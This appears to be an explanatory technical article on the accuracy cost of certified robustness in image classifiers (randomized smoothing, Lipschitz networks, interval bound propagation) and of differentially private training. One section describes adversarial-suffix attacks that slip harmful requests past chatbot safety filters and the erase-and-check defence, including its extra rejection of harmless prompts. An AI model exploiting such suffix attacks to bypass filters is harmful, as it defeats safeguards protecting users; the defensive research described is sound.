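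More computation might recover some of the loss at high noise. Carlini and colleagues used a single denoising step as a compromise, but they also tested a multi-step procedure that adds no fresh noise. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, this procedure raised the weaker classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy instead of once, and a certificate already takes thousands of copies.

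### Changing where the noise goes

All the methods so far use one noise level for every image, so a developer has to choose between high accuracy at small radii and some certificates at large ones. One remedy is to pick σ separately for each image, with little noise for a blurry bird and more for a large, distinctive lorry. But an attacker could then alter the image so that the software picks a different σ, which would invalidate the original proof. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that varying the noise is safe as long as σ stays constant throughout the certified ball around each image. The method can also choose the most suitable of several existing smoothed models for each image. According to the paper, it gives strong results at both small and large radii, which no single noise level can do, and needs only modest extra computation.

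HyCAS, a design from Dhar, Xia and colleagues' *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), adds randomness inside the network as well as to the image. Its certificate relies on a limit on how fast the network's averaged scores can change as the image changes, rather than on Cohen and colleagues' formula. If the scores can change at most twice as fast as the image, an attack smaller than a quarter of the gap between the top two scores cannot alter the answer. Limits of this kind normally multiply when layers are stacked, so two blocks with a limit of 2 could together have a limit of 4. The certificates are therefore valid only if the limit of 2 holds for the whole network, which Dhar and colleagues state it does.

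On CIFAR-10, HyCAS reached 70.1% certified accuracy at r = 0.25, with 85.4% clean accuracy. At r = 1, it reached 36.8% certified accuracy, with 80.7% clean accuracy. Both certified scores are slightly below those of the adversarially trained classifiers of 2019, but HyCAS's clean accuracy at r = 1 is more than 20 points higher.

Its ImageNet results are difficult to interpret because some of the listed radii may be wrong. Dhar and colleagues list plain randomized smoothing at 36.8% for r = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, but Cohen and colleagues reported 37% at that noise level for r = 1. The other non-zero entries in the row also match the 2019 results at twice the stated radius. HyCAS scores 55.6% at r = 0.5. If that radius is right, the score should be compared with the 49% reported in 2019 for r = 0.5, and the improvement is about 7 points. If the HyCAS radii are halved too, the score should be compared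 with the 37% for r = 1, and the improvement is about 19 points.

### Certificates for language model prompts

Gaussian noise works for images because pixel values are numbers, but a prompt is made of words, which can't be raised or lowered by a small amount. Attacks on chatbots also often add text instead of making small changes throughout. For example, an attacker may append a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request, chosen so that a safety filter lets the request through.

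Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives a guarantee against this attack. It deletes the last token of the prompt (a word or part of a word), then the last two, and so on up to a limit of k. It runs the safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added at most k tokens to the end, one of these versions is the original harmful request, so the method rejects the prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original. The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on ordinary harmful requests, which developers can measure without running any attacks.

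Erase-and-check can reject more harmless prompts than the filter alone, because each prompt has to pass many checks. Someone who asks "How do I kill a process that has frozen?" may be refused because the filter flags "How do I kill a". With k = 20, each prompt has to pass 21 checks. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, erase-and-check would reject 19% of harmless prompts. In practice, the share would probably be smaller, because the shortened versions resemble each other and the mistakes would tend to coincide.

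Stronger guarantees need many more checks. If the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, the software has to try deleting every combination of tokens that could have been inserted. For a prompt of 50 tokens and up to three insertions, it must check 20,876 versions, and a single false alarm rejects a harmless prompt. A more accurate filter would reduce the accuracy loss without any change to the proof, much as better denoisers did for images.

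The guarantee covers only added text. It does not cover an attacker who rewords the request or starts with a harmful request that the filter misses even without added text.

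## What does robustness cost when the network is built to change slowly?

A classifier gives every possible label a score and answers with the label that scores highest. If a developer knows how fast the scores can change as the image changes, a single run of the network is enough to prove that an answer is robust. The Lipschitz constant expresses this speed limit. A network F has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if

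‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of images x and x′, with both distances in the l2 measure.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that randomized smoothing relies on the same principle, because adding noise of strength σ stops Φ⁻¹(p) from changing faster than 1/σ. Lipschitz networks instead build the limit into their layers, so they need no noisy copies of the input and their certificates have no sampling error.

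### From a score gap to a radius

Suppose a network scores "stop sign" at 3.1 and the runner-up, "speed limit", at 2.5. An attacker has to close a gap of 0.6. If L is 1, changing the image by s moves the whole list of scores by a distance of at most s. The most efficient attack lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by s/√2 each, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 · s. The certified radius is therefore

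r = gap / (√2 · L).

For the stop sign, r is about 0.42, or 108/255. Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which require gaps of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 when L = 1. These radii are small. The first, about 0.14, is little more than half the smallest radius reported in most smoothing results.

A wide gap does not guarantee robustness if L is unknown. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

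Limiting L does not in itself reduce accuracy. Dividing every score by a thousand makes L a thousand times smaller without changing any answer, but it also shrinks the gaps by the same factor, so the certificates stay the same size. Accuracy falls when training has to produce wide gaps at a fixed L. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 with two loss functions, the formulas that training minimises. One version reached 93.2% clean accuracy, and the other reached 61.7% certified accuracy at 36/255.

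They also removed the 512 strongest directions of variation from the CIFAR-10 images, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still classified about 85% of the resulting test images correctly. A robust classifier has to ignore most of this faint but useful signal.

### Why multiplied bounds are loose

Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable, so developers bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. The product is a valid upper bound but usually far too large. For example, one layer might double horizontal distances and halve vertical ones, and the next might do the reverse. Each layer can double a distance, so the product is 4, but together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs would give a bound of about a million, making every certified radius about a million times smaller than necessary.

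Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input and preserves every distance, so one such matrix, or a stack of them, has a constant of exactly 1. The usual nonlinear step between layers, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which loses information. Most Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts the numbers in pairs and keeps them all.

The certified bounds are still somewhat loose. In *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) measured the gap by attacking their own CIFAR-10 network. At a perturbation radius of 36/255, certified accuracy was 65.8% and accuracy under attack was 70.3%, so a perfect proof could have added at most 4.5 points. At a radius of 1, the figures were 27.3% and 39.4%, so better proofs could have added up to 12.1 points.

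### Orthogonal layers from 2021 to 2025

An ordinary training step adds a small correction to a weight matrix, which destroys its orthogonality. Two methods from 2021 therefore train an unconstrained matrix V and convert it into an orthogonal one, W. Both start from A = V − Vᵀ, where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. The Cayley method uses

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Skew-orthogonal convolution uses the matrix exponential,

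W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The Cayley method requires inverting a matrix, which takes a lot of computation. The skew-orthogonal method uses an infinite series that software must cut short, so the result is only approximately orthogonal. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation radius of 36/255, the Cayley network had 61.4% certified accuracy and 74.6% clean accuracy. Araujo and colleagues list the skew-orthogonal network at 62.7% certified and 78.0% clean.

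Neither method worked well with very deep networks. These networks usually use residual blocks, which add a block's input x to its output g(x). If g has a constant of K, the usual bound on the sum's constant is 1 + K, but this is exact only if x and g(x) change in the same direction, which rarely happens in a space with many dimensions. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) solved this with LiResNet in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. They made g linear, so that x + g(x) is a single linear operation whose constant can be estimated directly, and moved the nonlinear steps to between the blocks.

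LiResNet also used a new loss function. The earlier loss widened only the gap between the correct label's score and that of its closest rival. On a dataset with 200 classes, the closest rival changed for more than 30% of images between one pass through the training data and the next, so progress against one rival could be lost to another. The new loss widens the gap to every rival at once. LiResNet was the first network to provide deterministic certificates on ImageNet.

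BRONet, from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, builds its layers from reflections:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This reverses the part of the input in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is orthogonal without computing a series. V can be narrow, which keeps the inverse small. BRONet's loss function gives less weight to images whose gaps are already wide, so training concentrates on the others.

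The choice of formula has little effect on certified accuracy. When Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the same modern architecture, with the same synthetic training images, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The Cayley layer scored 77.7%, about 16 points more than in its original network. Most of the progress since 2021 therefore came from architecture, loss functions and extra data.

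### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, introduced in January 2026, makes much larger networks practical. Its first idea is to keep the weights orthogonal throughout training, so that no conversion is necessary. Adding a correction to W is like taking a straight step from a point on a circle, which always leaves the circle. LipNeXt multiplies instead:

W ← W · exp(Δ),

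where Δ is a small matrix of the same type as A, calculated from the gradient. Since exp(Δ) is a slight rotation, W stays orthogonal. The steps are so small that the first few terms of the series are usually enough. Errors still accumulate, so after each pass through the training data the software replaces W with the nearest exactly orthogonal matrix.

The second idea concerns how the network combines information from neighbouring positions in an image. Most image networks do this with convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson proved that a convolution on a single channel (one layer of the image's numbers) with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if exactly one of its weights is non-zero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and flip the sign of its values.

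LipNeXt therefore uses shifts alone. It moves a sixteenth of the channels in each of four directions and leaves the other three-quarters in place. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shifts. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also reduced it, to 67.4%, possibly because the network lost information about position.

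The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with each row describing a single model.

| | Clean | r = 36/255 | r = 72/255 | r = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 2021 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| Almost-orthogonal layers, 2022 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet, 2025 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
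| BRONet with synthetic images | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt with synthetic images, 512 million parameters | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At 36/255, LipNeXt beats the Cayley network by 12 points in certified accuracy and 10 in clean accuracy, without synthetic images. At 108/255, progress has come mainly from data, and older methods still lead among networks trained without synthetic images. The almost-orthogonal network certifies 49.0%, but its clean accuracy is much lower. Araujo and colleagues reported 51.3% for their network in 2023, although the BRONet and LipNeXt papers both list it at 47.1%.

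### The cost on ImageNet

The ImageNet results below are clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. Neither LiResNet nor LipNeXt was trained on synthetic images, and LipNeXt's results at the two radii come from separately trained models.

| | Parameters | r = 36/255 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
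| BRONet with synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

Clean accuracy rose more than certified accuracy from LiResNet to the larger LipNeXt. The gains were 11.4 and 6.2 points at r = 36/255, and 22.2 and 8.2 points at r = 1. At r = 1, LiResNet could certify about three-quarters of the images it classified correctly, while LipNeXt can certify 55% of those it classifies correctly. Many of the images that only LipNeXt classifies correctly must have narrow score gaps.

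Both scores remain far below those of the best ordinary models, which reach around 90%. At r = 36/255, LipNeXt trails that figure by 33 points on unaltered images and by 49 points in certified accuracy, so about two-thirds of the certified shortfall is present before any attack. At r = 1, the gaps grow to 49 points on unaltered images and 68 points in certified accuracy. Differences in model size and training data explain part of these gaps. Smoothing does much better at r = 1, where Carlini and colleagues reached 54.3% certified accuracy in 2022.

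Certifying a Lipschitz network takes much less computation than certifying a smoothed one, so researchers can test Lipschitz networks on the full ImageNet validation set. Training has also become more efficient. On a machine with eight H100 chips, one pass through ImageNet takes 17.8 minutes for the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which is 23 times smaller.

LipNeXt is the newest image classifier in Brau and colleagues' tutorial of October 2026, and no later ImageNet record appears to have replaced it. The tutorial also reports no transformer certified at comparable radii. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, rely on attention, which multiplies together quantities computed from the input. The output can therefore change faster and faster as the input grows, so no finite L exists. Researchers have modified attention to give it a finite L, but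 Hu, Zou and colleagues found no version that matched LiResNet's certified accuracy.

### Larger networks

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson tested the effect of size on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with certificates at r = 1. In the first experiment every network had 32 layers, and only the width (the number of channels) varied:

| Width | 1,024 | 1,456 | 2,048 | 2,896 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
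| Clean, % | 40.5 | 43.5 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| Certified, % | 22.9 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

The networks range from 64 million to 1 billion parameters, roughly doubling in size at each step. Each step added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy and 2.3 to 3.2 points of clean accuracy, and the gains in certified accuracy showed no sign of slowing.

Adding layers worked less well. With the width fixed at 2,048, the results were:

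| Layers | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, % | 30.7 | 43.5 | 45.8 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
| Certified, % | 22.4 | 24.7 | 26.2 | 26.9 | 26.8 |

The third experiment fixed the size at 1 billion parameters, so deeper networks had to be narrower:

| Layers | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, % | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.7 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| Certified, % | 28.6 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 28.9 |

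Hu, Hu and Fredrikson conclude that 32 layers is the best depth for this size. The evidence is weak, because the network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048 has a certified score of 26.8% in one of the last two experiments and 28.9% in the other. That unexplained difference of 2.1 points is larger than the whole range of certified scores in the third experiment. The advantage of extra width over extra depth is larger and more reliable.

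### Too little data

On CIFAR-10, a small dataset, enlarging the network eventually lowered certified accuracy. Going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. This is robust overfitting, in which the network learns wide gaps for its training images that do not carry over to new ones. Prach and Lampert produced an extreme case, a network with almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at r = 1 but much worse results on test images.

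They also proved that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. In their example, each input consists of many large numbers, each 1 or −1, and one tiny number whose sign gives the label. The large numbers also determine the label, but through an arbitrary table with an entry for every combination. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the tiny number, but an attacker could set that number to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the table, which doubles in length with each additional large number. The need for more data is less extreme with real images. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training data added about 5 points of certified accuracy at 36/255.

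Synthetic images are an easy source of more training data. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, trained a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training photographs and used it to generate new ones. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was 69.2% with only real images, 78.1% with three synthetic images for every real one, and 75.4% with synthetic images alone. They discarded the fifth of the synthetic images that a separate classifier, pretrained on 940 million photographs, rated least convincing. This filtering brought in some outside knowledge, but it added less than half a percentage point on CIFAR-10.

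Researchers disagree about why the synthetic images help. Hu, Leino and colleagues thought their networks had too little capacity even for the existing data, and that synthetic images helped because they are easier to classify, which left more capacity for widening gaps. But Prach and Lampert fitted their training set perfectly and LipNeXt overfitted, which is evidence against a general lack of capacity. Lack of capacity may limit some networks and overfitting others, depending on their size. With synthetic images, doubling LipNeXt from 256 million to 512 million parameters improved certified accuracy at all three radii.

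On ImageNet, adding training data may be a more efficient way to raise certified accuracy than enlarging the network. BRONet trained with 2 million synthetic images reaches 40.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A LipNeXt model 23 times larger, trained without those images, certifies only slightly more, though its clean accuracy is nearly 5 points higher.

### Rounding errors

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Murray (2026) found in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that a formally verified program issued false certificates because its correctness proof ignored rounding in the network. Someone who controlled the network's weights could make the program issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii.

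Estimates of L can also be too low. The power method, a common technique that LiResNet uses, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes every certified radius too large. LipNeXt does not use it, but its developers train the network with 16-bit numbers to save time. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its constant then depends on the precision of the whole process. Murray's certifier addresses this by allowing for rounding both in the network and in its own calculations. He has tested it on fully connected networks, which are much simpler than LipNeXt.

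## What does proof against small changes to every pixel cost?

Changing every pixel value slightly can move an image a long way in l2 distance. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values, so changing each by 2/255 moves the image about 0.43, and changing each by 8/255 moves it about 1.74. Even at an l2 radius of 1, the smoothed classifiers described earlier certified fewer than half of CIFAR-10 images. Researchers who want l-infinity proofs therefore usually work with that measure directly. Their standard test radii on CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255.

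### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a lower and an upper limit for every number inside the network. The first intervals come from the image. At a radius of 0.1, for example, a pixel value of 0.5 becomes the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. Each layer then turns its input intervals into output intervals. Most layers multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights W and add constants b. If the input intervals have centres c and half-widths h, the output intervals have

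c′ = Wc + b and h′ = |W|h,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. A ReLU step replaces every negative limit with zero. After the last layer, each label has an interval of possible scores. If the lower limit for "stop sign" is above the upper limit for every other label, no change within the radius can alter the answer.

The intervals always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units each output x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always x − x = 0. IBP treats the two units as if they could vary independently, so its interval runs from 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

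Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that these crude limits work well for training. For each training image, they built a worst-case list of scores, with the correct label at its lower limit and every other label at its upper limit. They then minimised

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss).

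Training began as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and a radius of zero. κ then fell gradually to 1/2, and the radius rose to its target. Calculating the intervals takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On a small network for handwritten digits, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for an earlier certified method by Wong and colleagues.

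On CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by up to 8/255, interval bound propagation (IBP) reached 32.0% certified accuracy, compared with 21.8% for the older method of Wong and colleagues. IBP's clean accuracy was 49.5%, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training. At 2/255, IBP reached 50.0% certified and 70.2% clean accuracy, but the older method had higher certified accuracy, at 53.9%.

### Why networks that are easy to certify are less accurate

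The interval for each unit in the first layer is exact. Later layers introduce error when they combine units that depend on the same pixels, because the intervals do not record how those units vary together. Mao and colleagues note that the error grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Training can lower the worst-case loss by making the network more robust or by making the intervals narrower. Intervals narrow when weights shrink. They also narrow when a ReLU unit outputs zero for every permitted version of the image, since its interval then has zero width.

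Switching units off also makes exact proofs easier. An exact verifier may have to check two cases for each unit that could be on or off within the permitted range, so 20 such units can produce about a million combinations. After IBP training at 8/255, few images needed this extra work. Intervals alone certified 31.6% of the test images, and Gowal and colleagues' most thorough verification certified 32.0%.

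But a network with small weights and many inactive units can represent fewer useful patterns. Mao and colleagues measured how many units stayed active as the radius grew. On handwritten digits, networks trained with the more advanced certified methods had more active units at the larger radius than at the smaller one, as did networks trained against attacks. On CIFAR-10, only the attack-trained networks did.

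Training with tighter bounds has usually produced worse networks. One explanation is that a tight bound can jump when the weights change slightly, which makes it hard for training to improve the network. Interval bounds are looser but vary more smoothly. They still underlie most certified training, according to *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026).

### Mixing proofs with attacks

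CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers but calculates the limits on the final scores with linear formulas, which preserve some of the relationships between units. In the earlier example, the formulas would represent both units as x and correctly give a difference of 0.

Later methods stopped requiring the training loss to be a valid bound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. SABR first uses an attack to find a damaging version of the image, then passes only a small box around that version through the network. With a box one-tenth as wide, the error in the example shrinks from ±0.2 to ±0.02. MTL-IBP adds the loss on an attacked image to the interval loss, with weights the developer chooses. Putting more weight on the attack loss makes the network more accurate but harder to certify.

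Two methods from 2026 also train the certified network to imitate one trained against attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) matches the internal activity of the two networks, while *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) matches their output probabilities.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The four rows marked CTBench come from Mao and colleagues' comparison, which used one network design and tuned every method.

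| | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 32.0 |
| IBP, CTBench | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| CROWN-IBP, CTBench | 67.6 | 57.1 | 48.3 | 32.6 |
| SABR, CTBench | 77.9 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| De Palma, 2026 | 81.6 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 35.1 |
| Melis and colleagues, 2026 | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |

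From the first row to the last, certified accuracy rose by 15 points at 2/255 but by less than 4 at 8/255. Most of the gain at 8/255 came from training plain IBP better, with improved starting weights and extra normalisation layers. The best result of 2026 is only about half a point above CTBench's IBP. That difference means little, because Melis and colleagues' own method scored 35.6% instead of 35.8% in a separate comparison with the same settings.

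Ordinary networks also improved over this period. CTBench's network reaches 91.3% with ordinary training, 8 points more than the ordinary networks of 2018. The gap between the accuracy of ordinary networks and certified accuracy shrank from 33 points to 26 at 2/255, but grew from 51 points to 55 at 8/255.

One difference between the two radii is how much a powerful verifier can add. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, quick approximate checks certified 51.4% of images, and a verifier that splits the problem into cases raised this to 63.2%. At 8/255, the same step raised certified accuracy only from 34.6% to 35.4%. A developer working at the smaller radius can therefore train a more accurate network with looser intervals and use the verifier to certify images that the quick checks miss, but this strategy gains very little at the larger radius.

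Accuracy has also improved on more varied photographs, though only at a very small radius. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64-by-64 pixels, Gowal and colleagues reached 16.0% clean and 6.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255 in 2018. De Palma later reached 28.6% and 14.1%. Some of the certified gain may come from the verifier, because the 2018 figure relied on intervals alone.

### Tuning every method equally

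Most published comparisons show only one network per method. Kaulen and colleagues searched for each method's whole Pareto front. They trained the same seven-layer design with IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on three benchmarks: CIFAR-10 at each of the two standard radii, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, at 1/255.

Each method got 300 trials per benchmark, split into three searches of 100. The searches used a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next settings that seemed most likely to extend the front. These included general settings such as the learning rate, the training radius, the attacks, and the shift from ordinary to worst-case loss. Quick approximate proofs scored each trial, and a full verifier then checked a selection of networks from the front.

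The table gives the clean accuracy and then the certified accuracy, in per cent, of one retuned network per method and benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues chose these networks to compare with the CTBench results.

| | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 56.1 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
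| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

Some methods had been badly under-tuned, even in CTBench. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost 9 points of clean accuracy and 4 of certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR gained about 12 and 6 points, respectively. The two older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, had underperformed partly because later researchers dropped the gradual shift from ordinary to worst-case loss that Gowal and colleagues used. Restoring it improved both.

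At 8/255, better tuning mostly raised clean accuracy, and the certified scores stayed within about a point of each other. All four methods contributed networks to the combined Pareto front. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled, with only marginal gains since the first IBP results. At 2/255, however, MTL-IBP still beats IBP by more than 8 points of certified accuracy and almost 11 points of clean accuracy when both are tuned equally.

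These scores are probably too high, because the main searches tuned on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, the fronts were worse everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. The smaller training set may explain some of the drop, if the networks in the repeat trained on only the remaining four-fifths of the images.

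Chance also affects which networks reach the front, because the search trained each one only once. Retraining them with three random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. Kaulen and colleagues therefore disregard differences from earlier results of 0.5 points or less.

### The cost of being robust and the cost of proving it

Attack-tested accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a standard set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% attack-tested accuracy at 8/255. The attack-tested figure is 39.5 points above the 35.8% certified accuracy of Melis and colleagues. But the leading attack-trained models are much larger than the certified ones and often learn from extra images, so requiring a proof is not the only difference.

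De Palma's experiments allow a closer comparison because the attack-trained and certified networks have the same design. The ordinary network in the table is CTBench's version of that design. The certified scores cover only the first 500 test images, and all figures are in per cent.

| | Clean | Attack-tested | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 | – | – |
| Attack-trained, 2/255 | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 |
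| Certified, 2/255 | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.4 |
| Attack-trained, 8/255 | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| Certified, 8/255 | 55.1 | 36.8 | 35.8 |

When each pixel can change by up to 8/255, training the network against attacks lowers clean accuracy by 13 points, and making its robustness provable lowers it by another 23. At 2/255, the losses are 3 and 7 points. By this estimate, about a third of the lost clean accuracy comes from making the network robust, and the rest comes from making that robustness provable.

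Requiring provability lowers attack-tested accuracy much less, by about 5 points at 8/255 and 3 at 2/255. A better verifier could raise the certified accuracy of the 8/255 certified network by only about a point, because it is already that close to the network's attack-tested accuracy.

The split is only approximate, partly because attacks can miss weaknesses. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that survived a strong attack with ten random restarts, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network read it as a two. The attack-trained network's certified accuracy of 0.0% may also understate its robustness, because the verifier often ran out of time. Its true robust accuracy at 8/255 could be anywhere from almost zero to 41.6%. If it is well below 41.6%, part of the 23-point loss came from making the network more robust, not just from making its robustness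 provable.

The accuracy lost to robustness also depends on the training data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a larger network against attacks at 8/255. With only the CIFAR-10 photographs, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy, about the same as De Palma's small attack-trained network. With nine generated images added for every real one, its clean accuracy rose to 94.4% and its accuracy under attack rose from 56.9% to 73.8%, though this attack was weaker than the standard set. Much of the 13-point loss may therefore come from a shortage of data. Bunzel found that the ten most robust models on the leaderboard were on average only 6 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model.

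The small attack-trained network's 41.6% is only about 6 points above the best certified accuracy in the table of methods. The other 34 points of the gap to the leaderboard come from larger networks, more data and better training against attacks. Certified networks might also gain from some of these. Synthetic images have already helped Lipschitz networks, but slow verification limits the size of networks that case-splitting can certify.

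The accuracy lost in exchange for proof also depends on the type of network. Melis and colleagues list 54.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255 for SortNet, a Lipschitz network built for the l-infinity measure. SortNet's certified accuracy is almost 5 points higher than that of their own method, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius. At 2/255, however, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.9%, about 8 points lower than that of the best ReLU networks.

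## How much accuracy does private training cost image classifiers?

Unlike a robustness certificate, which limits how a finished model responds to its input, differential privacy limits the training so that no single image can have much influence on the model. The usual method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which took its present form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016).

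### One step of DP-SGD

An ordinary network learns in many small steps. At each one, the training software takes a batch of images and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each weight in the network increased slightly. It then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. A DP-SGD step has more parts:

1. The software picks a random batch, giving every training image the same small chance q of being in it.
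2. It calculates a separate gradient for each image.
3. It clips the gradients. Any gradient longer than a limit C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
5. It divides the result by the expected batch size and moves the weights.
6. It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and training stops before the total exceeds the budget.

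In a toy example, a network has two weights, the batch has two images, and C and σ are both 1. The first image's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second image's gradient is (−0.6, 0), which has length 0.6, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The clipped gradients add up to (0, 0.8). If the noise is (0.9, −0.5), the noisy sum is (0.9, 0.3), and halving it gives (0.45, 0.15). Ordinary training would have used the plain average, (1.2, 2).

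Adding or removing one image changes the clipped sum by a vector of length at most 1. The noise is about as large, so the update reveals little about whether that image was in the batch.

### Bias, noise and batch size

Clipping distorts learning even without noise. In the toy example, the first image's gradient on the first weight is five times as large as the second image's and has the opposite sign. After clipping, the two cancel and the first weight doesn't change. Clipping reduces the influence of images with large gradients, which are often the ones the model gets most wrong.

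A higher limit C reduces this bias, but the noise grows in proportion to C. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier experiments found a wide range of small limits worked almost equally well, which suggests that noise does more damage than clipping. A proof in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) also supports this. It shows that clipping mostly shortens the average gradient without turning it, and that any remaining error in direction depends on how much the images' gradients differ from each other. The two toy gradients differ a lot, so clipping turns their average sharply.

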